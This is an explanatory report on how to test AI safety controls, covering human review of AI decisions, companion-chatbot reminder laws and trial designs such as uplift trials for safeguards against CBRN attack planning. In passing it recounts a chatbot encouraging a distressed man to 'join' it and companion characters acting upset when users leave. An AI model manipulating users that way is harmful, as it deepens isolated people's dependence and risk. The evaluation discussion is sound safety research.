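A reviewer might catch 90% of an AI's errors and wrongly overturn 3% of its correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer misses 30 errors and adds 21, so errors fall from 300 to 51. If the AI is wrong in only 20 cases, the same reviewer misses 2 and adds about 29, so errors rise from 20 to about 31. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful about overruling an AI when it is more accurate.

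Trials with language models suggest that doctors are near this point on some tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better than doctors without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In the third, from 2026, doctors made better diagnoses when the AI gave either a first or a second opinion, but again were not reliably better than the AI alone. These trials offered doctors help rather than requiring them to check the AI's answers, and they used test cases, where a doctor can't examine the patient or notice that the record is wrong. But they provide little evidence that a doctor's review removes more errors than it adds on such cases.

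Oversight also tends to be weakest where people want help most. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors and made no difference to those of specialists. When the suggestions were biased, much of that improvement disappeared. Less experienced doctors benefit from the model because they lack some of the knowledge needed for a diagnosis, which also makes it hard for them to tell when the model is wrong.

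### Explanations

Article 14 calls for overseers to interpret an AI's output with the available tools, and many frameworks, including FUTURE-AI, call for explanations. Explanations are meant to let people notice when a model has reached its answer for a bad reason.

Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test of this idea in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They gave clinicians descriptions of patients and advice from AI models, some of which were systematically biased. The biased advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and *AI Consilium* notes that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

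The Joint Research Centre's experiment also suggests that explanations don't prevent biased decisions, but it can't isolate their effect because every professional who saw an AI also saw its reasons. The generic AI's screen showed a plus for being male and a minus for being female, yet people followed this AI no less than the fair one. The gender grades themselves had only a marginal influence on choices, but the nationality grades moved people towards Germans.

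Language models write their explanations in fluent sentences, which could make them easier to check or just more persuasive. Some evidence suggests that they persuade. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. In the study of rare blood diseases, having the model reason at greater length didn't undo the harm from its biased answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

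The same review reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to verify. This suggests that explanations might help if they point to evidence people can check. A doctor has nothing to check when a model writes that a patient has an infection "because the clinical picture is consistent with it". But if the model cites a blood result from Tuesday, the doctor can look at it in a few seconds and may find that it belongs to someone else. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, recommends testing this by comparing people who work alone, people who see an AI's prediction, and people who also see reasons linked to evidence. Until someone runs this test on a given product, there is little evidence that requiring explanations would prevent errors.

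### Should providers have to test their overseers?

While the AI Act was still a draft, a researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine proposed making such experiments compulsory. The conformity assessment, which establishes whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, would include randomised trials of whether people can use the AI's good advice and reject its bad advice. The researcher argued that if an AI had biases that oversight couldn't prevent, nobody should use it in that form. The researcher acknowledged that oversight sometimes works, as when British child welfare staff corrected an algorithm's mistakes. But in the researcher's own experiment, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

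The final text of Article 14 doesn't require a trial. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call empirical testing a potential "gold standard" but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to impose the cost on every high-risk system, a category the Commission expected to include 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. They suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the latest research or include a checklist that psychologists have verified. That would be cheaper, but a provider could then comply by relying on experiments with other people and other software, and the studies of radiologists and pathologists show that such evidence can be badly misleading.

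The cost of a trial need not be enormous. In the Joint Research Centre's study, payments to applicants and professionals for their choices and results came to about €10,000, based on the reported averages. Recruiting the professionals and paying the researchers must have cost much more, so the $300,000 experiment planned by one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees may be a better guide to the full cost. Sellers of similar products could share a trial, and a regulator could begin with systems that affect many people.

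Trials are also artificial, which may bias their results in either direction. Overseers may be more careful than usual because they know they are being observed (the Hawthorne effect), so a trial would overstate how well the control works. But people with nothing at stake may try less hard, and the participants who accepted a biased AI's candidates weren't going to work with them. A trial should therefore match the real job and its incentives as closely as possible.

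Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the causes of automation bias include workload and working conditions. The deployer controls these, so a trial by the provider before sale would miss them. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous assessment of whether human control works, which would at least catch an interface that passed its trial and then failed in an understaffed office.

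Delay is a weaker objection for most products. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study made their choices within about ten weeks. That is short compared with the years a bank might use a lending system, but providers may update their models every few months. They could limit repeat trials to updates that change what the overseer sees or the kinds of mistakes the AI makes.

The hardest objection is that people may disagree about which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of an AI that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails a common test that requires at least 80%, but with so few applicants an employer could reasonably judge the process fair. An experiment can partly avoid this problem. Wilson and colleagues didn't need to know who would have made the best nurse or construction manager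 to see that people's choices followed the AI's racial bias.

The proposal to ban a system that remains biased under human oversight is less convincing than the proposal to test it. At Jobindex, recruiters who used the software still contacted women at 0.854 times the rate for men, so a strict rule would forbid the software. But these recruiters appear to have been at least as fair as those who worked without it. A ban makes more sense when people do worse with the AI than without it.

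### Accountability and the right to contest

Defenders of oversight can point to two benefits that the experiments don't measure. Oversight provides someone to answer for a decision, as Arizona's law on insurance denials does, and it lets a person consider circumstances that the AI system never did. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) argues for the first because a court can't hold an AI system liable, and illustrates the second with a student whose marks have fallen because of trouble at home.

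Article 14 itself gives this reply some support, since the fundamental rights it protects include the right to an effective remedy. But evidence about oversight is still needed, because accountability also depends on what the overseer does. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that in its *SCHUFA* judgment, on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if a person formally had the power to decide otherwise. How often overseers depart from the AI's advice, and why, is therefore relevant to this right as well as to accuracy.

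It is also somewhat unfair to hold a person responsible for errors that nearly anyone in the same position would miss. If most junior radiologists accept a wrong suggestion, making one of them liable allows the injured patient to sue but does little to protect future patients. The company that designed the screen, or the hospital that set the workload, could have done more to prevent the mistake.

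An explanation may be worth requiring so that people can contest a decision, even if it does not help the overseer. A woman whom a bank has refused a loan knows her own income, so if the explanation shows the wrong figure, she can spot the mistake faster than any reviewer. Ljungholm (2026) argues that opaque systems turn the right to be heard into "an empty formality", and that the authorities who should enforce that right lack the training and resources to check how the systems work.

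Researchers could also test this by giving people refusals that contain known mistakes, with and without an explanation, and counting how many people find the mistake, how many appeal, and how often the person who hears the appeal changes the decision. If appeals over real mistakes hardly ever succeed, the right to contest protects almost no one, whoever signed the original decision.

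## Can an untested requirement do harm?

People who review an AI's decisions can add errors as well as remove them, and researchers have measured both. New York and California now require companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants, to remind users that they are not talking to a human. Nobody has yet measured the side effects of this control. The reminder costs little, but some researchers think it could hurt the isolated people who most need protection.

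### What New York and California require

New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), covers users of every age. California's is narrower. According to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, most users get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* shows that the law requires repeated reminders only for users the operator knows are minors.

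| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | All users, at the start of an interaction, but not necessarily more than once a day | Anyone whom the chatbot might mislead, and all known minors |
| Repeated reminder | All users, at least every three hours while the interaction continues | Known minors, at least every three hours by default |
| What the reminder must convey | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificial and not human, and the user should take a break |

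New York's AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025. It exempts customer service bots and workplace productivity tools, among others, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

The original bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would also have required the notice to include the statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted section omits this, though some descriptions of the law still include it. The omission matters because being told bluntly that a companion feels nothing could affect a lonely user quite differently from being told that it is software.

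### What legislators expected reminders to do

Legislators had evidence that companion chatbots could be dangerous, but not that reminders would make them safer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) cites news reports and lawsuits about teenagers who harmed themselves, a magazine essay on addictive AI, and a report in which OpenAI described testers who seemed to be forming bonds with a model. A later analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), adds more cases and some research linking companion use with loneliness. Neither cites a study of whether reminders reduce attachment or harm.

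At that stage, the California bill would have required chatbots to remind every user that they aren't human. Technology companies' trade groups called this unnecessary for general-purpose chatbots, which people are less likely to mistake for humans. The Assembly committee replied that the bill was about "emotional entanglement" as well as deception. Reducing entanglement is a reasonable aim, but it makes the reminder harder to justify. The reminder obviously helps someone who thinks the chatbot is human, but it is less clear why it would weaken an emotional attachment.

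The simplest explanation has four steps:

1. Users forget that they are talking to software.
2. The reminder corrects them.
3. They become less attached to the chatbot.
4. They suffer less harm, such as isolation or self-harm.

Alex Bores, a member of New York's Assembly, gave a subtler version in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025). He accepted that users know they are talking to an AI, but said they start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". His version doesn't depend on the first step, but it still depends on the third and fourth.

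### Do users forget?

Most adults apparently know that a chatbot isn't a person. Researchers at Data & Society, a research institute, spent more than a year talking to chatbot users, therapists and developers about emotional support from chatbots. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, reports that the participants generally understood what they were talking to and still found comfort in it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of relationship research, uses the term "dual consciousness" for knowing that a chatbot can't care about you while still feeling connected to it.

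Some people do mistake chatbots for humans. The Assembly committee describes a Belgian man, anxious about climate change, who came to believe that his chatbot was a real person before he died by suicide. Children may be confused more often. In *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, Kitson (2026) reports that the psychologist Sherry Turkle cites interviews with parents whose children are convinced that there is a person inside the phone or computer. Such interviews show that the confusion exists, but not how common it is or whether a notice would end it.

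### Do reminders weaken attachment?

No one appears to have published a trial of reminders on companion chatbots. The nearest experiment is about political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults hold a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy. They randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

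- no disclosure;
- a card before the conversation and a permanent banner during it, both stating that the content was AI-generated;
- the same label, plus the chatbot's instructions to persuade people and to hide that aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label, so the label made practically no difference. The label also didn't much change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot; the researchers could rule out a change of more than about five points out of 100 in either direction. Nearly everyone in the labelled group remembered the label, but 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them little new information.

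Disclosing the chatbot's instructions did give people new information. It cut the rise in support to 6.3 points and made people rate the chatbot about five points colder than they did with the label alone.

This is good evidence that telling adults what they already know changes little in a short conversation. It is weaker evidence about companion chatbots, because nobody becomes attached to a chatbot in two to six exchanges about public policy. A reminder might matter more to someone who has spent months talking to the same character, or they might stop noticing it.

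*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), a field study, followed ordinary use for longer. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser tool that flagged possible problems in their conversations, including flattery and claims to human feelings. Nearly all reported greater awareness of AI's potential harms, but this did not necessarily lead to visible changes in behaviour. One participant reported putting less emotion into messages after noticing how much the chatbot flattered them. The tool gave people more to think about than a fixed notice does, because it pointed to particular passages and explained the concern. Elangovan and colleagues note that people tend to stop paying attention to repeated or poorly timed warnings.

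Teenagers' own accounts also suggest that knowledge isn't enough. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts and found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. One user knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Others sounded less certain, including one who sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in a chat or in ordinary life.

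These accounts can't show how often knowledge fails to help. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress, so teenagers who remembered that the chatbot was software and lost interest were unlikely to appear. They also used a language model to infer from the text which posts teenagers had probably written, and nobody verified the writers' ages. The accounts are still a serious problem for the assumed mechanism, because they describe people who had the information a reminder supplies and suffered anyway.

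### Would weaker attachment mean less harm?

In one large experiment, talking to a chatbot did some harm on average. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days. This group became lonelier and less satisfied with life than people who carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to an AI also ate more meals alone. But *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

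Neither experiment isolates the effect of attachment. The French participants may have become lonelier because the conversations left less time for other people, or because dwelling on their problems made them feel worse. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that the evidence does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. A reminder might therefore help more by getting people to stop talking for a while than by changing how they feel about the chatbot.

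California's reminder at least suggests a break. In *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* (Flack Broadcasting), New York's governor also described her state's notices as a way to "interrupt extended use". But the section on notices doesn't require the chatbot to pause, so a user can read the notice and keep chatting. Many people will also never see a repeated reminder. The Assembly committee cites an estimate that the average user of Character.AI, a popular companion service, spends about two hours a day on it, which is too short to trigger the three-hour notice even in one sitting. Heavier users will see it, and they may be at greatest risk.

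### How a reminder might make things worse

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, make the main case against the laws in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and form strong attachments anyway.

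They also think that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or gossip about them at school or work, and confiding in someone tends to create closeness. A reminder that no human is listening could encourage people to confide more. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a three-week experiment that supports part of this. When the chatbot disclosed things about itself, users disclosed more in return and felt greater intimacy. But the experiment varied what the chatbot disclosed, and all the users may have been equally aware that it was a machine.

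Their third concern is that reminders could cause distress. Some users are grateful for a chatbot's support and sad that it isn't human, and a reminder could bring that sadness back when they are most alone. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo warns that reminding people that their only companion can't be reached in this reality might, in extreme cases, encourage suicidal thoughts about joining that companion.

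Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue from related studies and report no trial of reminders. Their first two points are also in tension. If users already know that the chatbot is artificial, a reminder can make them confide more only by bringing that fact to mind. Bores expects reminders to weaken attachment in the same way. Either effect is possible, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding on warmth gives little support to either.

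The evidence that reminders cause distress is limited but hard to dismiss. *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (The State News, 2026) quotes one doctoral student who uses chatbots and predicted that a reminder would make him "really feel miserable". The Belgian case could support either side of the argument. A reminder might have corrected the man's belief that the chatbot was a real person, but the chatbot had also encouraged him to "join" it, and Campos-Castillo fears that a reminder could reinforce that idea.

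Critics of the current notices disagree about timing. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may be less harmful in calmer conversations and want researchers to find out when operators should pause them. Oduro recommends disclosures during emotionally heavy exchanges, with information about the chatbot's limits and signs of dependence. A three-hour timer follows neither recommendation, since it goes off regardless of the conversation's emotional tone. A trial that randomly varied the timing and wording of reminders, and gave some users none, could settle much of this disagreement.

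### The case for the laws

A reminder is a line of text, so operators can add one with little effort. It can also be justified even if it doesn't reduce injuries, because people have a right not to be deceived about whom they are talking to. The Assembly committee describes a commercial phone bot that users could easily get to pose as a human, although the bill exempted bots used only for customer service.

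The argument against deception strongly supports an honest first notice. It gives much less support to a fourth or fifth reminder to the same well-informed adult, since nobody is deceiving that person. California's final law follows this distinction fairly closely. The case for repetition is strongest for children, because more of them may be confused and they may lose track of time. But the law requires these reminders only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a child who gives a false age may get none. A child too young to read may not benefit from a written reminder.

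Reminders also have some professional support. The State News reports that an American Psychological Association health advisory encourages developers to include them. That is a reason to take reminders seriously, but it isn't a substitute for measuring their effects.

### Three routes to harm

The first way an untested requirement can do harm is through a direct side effect, which can outweigh the benefit even if it is rare. Suppose a million people use companion chatbots and 2% of them think they are talking to a human. Reminders that the chatbot is an AI spare one in 100 of these 20,000 people serious distress, which is 200 people. If the reminders cause serious distress to only one in 2,000 of the other 980,000, they harm 490. These numbers are invented, but a side effect this rare would be easy to miss. In a study of 1,000 users who already knew they were talking to an AI, there would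 be about a 61% chance that nobody suffered it, so an absence of complaints is weak evidence of safety.

A useless control can also harm people by reassuring them. A parent who hears that the law makes chatbots "safe and transparent", as the sponsor of California's bill put it, may check a child's phone less often. An operator can show that it sent every notice on time, much as Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect use of surgical checklists, and a regulator may take this as evidence that users are safer. Nobody has measured whether reminder laws have this effect on parents or regulators.

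The last way an untested requirement can do harm is by taking effort away from better controls. Early versions of California's bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more. Such a rule acts on the product instead of asking the user to resist it. It also addresses a behavior described in the Reddit study, where characters seemed upset when users said they were leaving. Oduro, who lists reminder bills in five more states, writes that companion laws typically put few limits on design except for minors.

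This doesn't show that reminders pushed the other measures out, because the limits on engagement faced separate opposition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that they would violate free speech. New York and California also required operators to have procedures for responding to suicidal users. New York's version, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements and referrals to crisis services. Those procedures need testing too, but they are meant for people in immediate danger, whereas most people who see a reminder already know the information it contains.

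## How could the effect of a control be measured?

A company can test chatbot reminders by withholding them from a random half of its users, but few controls are this easy to test. Others are meant to prevent harms too rare to count, or must work against people who try to get around them. Researchers can choose from several methods, listed here from those that test the control most directly to those that measure the harm most directly.

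| Method | Counterfactual | What it can show | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | The same inputs without the control | Whether the control catches known failures | Real inputs differ from test inputs |
| Simulated use | Similar people doing the same task without the control | Whether people use the control as intended | People act differently when nothing is at stake |
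| Uplift trial | Similar people with ordinary tools, or with the safeguard switched off | How much AI adds to what people can do, and how much of that a safeguard removes | Practice tasks may not predict real attacks |
| Randomised deployment | Similar users or sites that carry on as before | The effect in ordinary use, including poor compliance | The control also affects the comparison group |
| Staggered introduction | Sites that have not started yet | The same, where every site will eventually get the control | Other things change over the same months |
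| Comparison between jurisdictions | The trend in a place without the rule | The effect of the law itself | The places would have diverged anyway |

The methods further down the table cover more of the chain from compliance to harm, but they take longer and need more people. It makes sense to start with the methods at the top, because a filter that misses known attacks in bench tests is unlikely to do better against real ones.

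The choice of counterfactual can change the measured effect. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* discusses a four-week trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in which the comparison group was on a waiting list. Waiting may itself make people feel worse, so Therabot might have seemed less effective compared with a support group. Lawmakers sometimes leave the comparison undefined. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that lead people into harmful decisions they "would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin could find no definition of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines.

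### Testing the control and its users

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran a typical component test. They gave an AI system the earlier mammograms of 429 women whose breast cancer was found between two screening rounds. Two radiologists then checked whether the system had marked the right spot. This is a cheap way to find out whether software can detect signs that a screening programme missed. But every woman in the sample had cancer, so the test couldn't show how many healthy women the software would wrongly flag. It also couldn't show whether a radiologist would have acted on the software's marks.

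Tests on old data can also give misleading results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms and then ran it at 12 working sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the system's cut-off needed resetting. An AI company can test a new filter the same way, by running it on live conversations without blocking anything and recording what it would have blocked.

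Neither kind of test involves a person relying on the control. For experiments with people, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Comparing the last two shows how much a human reviewer adds. The Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment had no AI-alone condition.

### Uplift trials

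An uplift trial measures how much more people can do with an AI system than with the tools they already have. Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio. If 10% of people complete a task with the internet alone and 30% complete it with both the internet and a model, the uplift is 3.

To test a safeguard, researchers can compare the success rates of three groups: people without the model, people using it without the safeguard, and people using it with the safeguard on. Suppose the rates are 10%, 30% and 15%. The model alone added 20 percentage points, and the safeguard removed 15 of them, or three-quarters. If the unguarded model doesn't raise the success rate, the safeguard has no increase to remove, however many requests it blocks.

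That may have happened in the Active Site laboratory trial, which found no significant difference between novices with and without language models. But only nine people completed the core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a plausible range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The group with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated the uplift at about 1.4, again with a range that included no effect.

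A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore a poor basis for calling a model safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers set the largest acceptable uplift beforehand and call the model safe only if the whole plausible range of uplift lies below it. They suggest 5 as an example of the smallest uplift that should cause concern. The Active Site result is reassuring with a limit of 5 but not with a limit of 2.

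Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues set such criteria before running a study for Amazon on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack planning (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). They defined who counted as a non-expert, which stages a plan had to cover and how many casualties the scenario had to involve (at least 100). One group planned with a search engine, another with the model, and a third planned with a search engine on the first day and revised with the model on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

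The baseline made a large difference. Plans written with the model sometimes earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the study confirmed material uplift in only one of the four domains. Because nobody revised a plan without the model, the third group's results can't separate the model's help from the benefit of a second day's work.

Most uplift trials are small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 such studies. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) defends small studies, arguing that they should describe how AI changes people's work rather than test a hypothesis, since regulators don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision. Description is useful to someone designing a safeguard because it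 shows where novices get stuck. But a company deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold does face a go/no-go decision, as does a legislator deciding whether to keep a rule.

Researchers can recruit more people if the tasks need only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants answered biology questions or completed coding tasks. Such studies leave out the manual work at which most of Active Site's novices failed. Vaccaro and colleagues say researchers should rely on a safe practice task only after showing that it predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest that it should explain more than 25% of the variation in that performance, which is a fairly low threshold.

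### Trials in ordinary use

In a randomised deployment, some users or sites get the control and others carry on as before, as in the Gujarat audit trial. The comparison is no longer valid if the control reaches both groups. For example, an attacker with two accounts can find out which has the weaker filter and use that one. Even in Active Site's supervised laboratory, where the network blocked language models for the internet-only group, four of that group's 76 members reported occasional use of AI tools.

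Researchers can limit such leaks by assigning whole hospitals or regions to each group, but this requires more people. Patients in the same hospital share staff and equipment, so their results are correlated. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people at each site and ρ is the correlation between them. With 1,000 patients per hospital, a correlation of 0.001 roughly doubles the sample.

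Imperfect compliance reduces the measured effect of a control, and a test of a requirement should include that reduction. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* cites a Dutch trial that invited some women with very dense breasts to an extra MRI scan. Cancers found between screening rounds were 50% less common among invited women than among those not invited, and more than 80% less common among women who had the scan. The 50% figure measures the effect of a policy of offering scans. The larger figure may partly reflect differences between women who accept an invitation and women who decline.

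When every site will eventually get the control, researchers can randomise the order in which sites start, as in the Norwegian trial of surgical checklists. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions a similar trial of AI in acute stroke care at four centres. If four centres start one at a time, there are only 24 possible orders, so even the most favourable pattern could arise by chance one time in 24.

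Change over time is the greater problem in measuring the effect of AI controls, because models and users both improve during the rollout. Researchers have to compare sites already using the control with sites still waiting for it in the same month, not just compare each site with its own past. The same review describes a study in which the rate at which doctors found adenomas (growths that can become bowel cancer) without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI use became routine. Doctors could have lost skill, but the study had no comparison group of clinics that never used the AI, so it can't rule out other causes.

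Comparisons between jurisdictions estimate a rule's effect by subtracting the trend in a place that didn't adopt it. Suppose AI-related injuries fall from 50 to 40 per million people in a country that adopts a rule, and from 60 to 54 in a neighbour that doesn't. If injuries in the first country would otherwise have fallen by 6 per million, as they did in the neighbour, the rule prevented 4 injuries per million. If they would have fallen by 10%, which was also the neighbour's rate, it prevented 5. These figures don't show which assumption is right, though several years of earlier figures would help. Companies can also undermine the comparison by introducing the same safeguard in both countries in response to the rule. Injuries would then fall equally in both, and the comparison would show no effect even though the rule worked.

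### The arithmetic of rare harm

Harm may still be possible even if a test produces none. If the chance of harm in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the upper limit on the risk at 95% confidence. After 300 trials without harm, the risk per trial could still be about 1 in 100. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without harm, and one harmful result in 30,000 trials would raise it to about 1 in 6,300.

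The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. A company that generates 30,000 test prompts from ten templates has tested closer to ten situations than to 30,000.

To show that a control reduces a harm, researchers need enough harm in the comparison group to see the difference. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5% chance of a false positive, the number of people in each group is roughly:

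n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the control and p₂ the risk with it.

| Risk without the control | Risk with it | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 | 0.5 per 1,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 0.75 per 1,000 | 220,000 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 0.9 per 1,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 per 100,000 | 0.5 per 100,000 | 4.7 million |

The second row could describe the same control as the first, with half the staff ignoring it. That nearly quintuples the sample.

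Experts disagree about whether it is more important to avoid false positives or false negatives. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) allows only a 0.5% chance of a false positive for new causal claims. Vaccaro and colleagues keep 5% but want 95% power, because an uplift trial that misses a dangerous model does more damage than a false alarm. Either change raises the required sample size from 47,000 to about 80,000. The right choice depends on the trial's purpose. In a trial of whether a safeguard works, a false positive is the more dangerous mistake, because people will then rely on a safeguard that does nothing.

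### A trial with 106,000 women

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden, which is a safety control. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of whether AI could safely replace part of this human check. The trial, one of the few AI trials on this scale, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to double reading or to a version in which AI scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images with scores up to 9 and two read those with a 10, with the AI's marks to help them.

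With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily prevent more harm, because some grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the woman. The main outcome was interval cancer, which appears between a clear screening and the next one. These cancers tend to be aggressive and have a relatively poor prognosis. Screening failed to help these women in time, so the interval cancer rate measures harm more directly than the detection rate does.

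Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for those screened without it, or about 82 cases against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. They didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that it "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would take around 590,000 women per group, eleven times as many as the trial had.

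AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 surfaced before the next screening. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at later screenings, and finding them earlier may still help. Others may never have caused harm. The trial's sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, but this difference doesn't show how many of the extra cancers were harmful. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises even when the extra cancers are harmless.

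Nobody measured unnecessary treatment or deaths from breast cancer. The evidence is strong enough to justify replacing some double reading with AI, because the aim was to save radiologists' time without making screening much worse. It would be weaker support for a rule requiring AI in order to save lives.

### When can a surrogate stand in for harm?

A surrogate outcome is valid if a control's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the harm. A correlation between the surrogate and the harm isn't enough. For example, hospitals that file many incident reports may have fewer injuries because their managers care about safety. Requiring other hospitals to file more reports wouldn't make their managers care more, so it might not reduce injuries.

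To validate a surrogate, researchers would:

1. collect trials of similar controls that measured both the surrogate and the harm;
2. compare the size of the two effects in each trial;
3. work out how large a change in the surrogate has to be before it predicts less harm;
4. check that prediction against a trial they had left out.

AI researchers usually can't complete the first step, because hardly any trials of AI controls have counted harm. Even a surrogate that has been reliable for years can fail when a new control works differently from earlier ones. For example, doctors judge colonoscopies mainly by how often they find adenomas. In one trial covered by *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI raised that rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, but the gain was concentrated in small growths, and the trial didn't measure cancer. A doctor who finds more adenomas by looking more carefully may prevent more cancers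 than software that mostly finds more tiny growths.

Until someone completes the four steps, researchers can at least test the next link. For a biological filter, they would check whether people whose questions are blocked find the same information elsewhere within an hour, and whether those who don't then fail at the task.

### Why incident reports mislead

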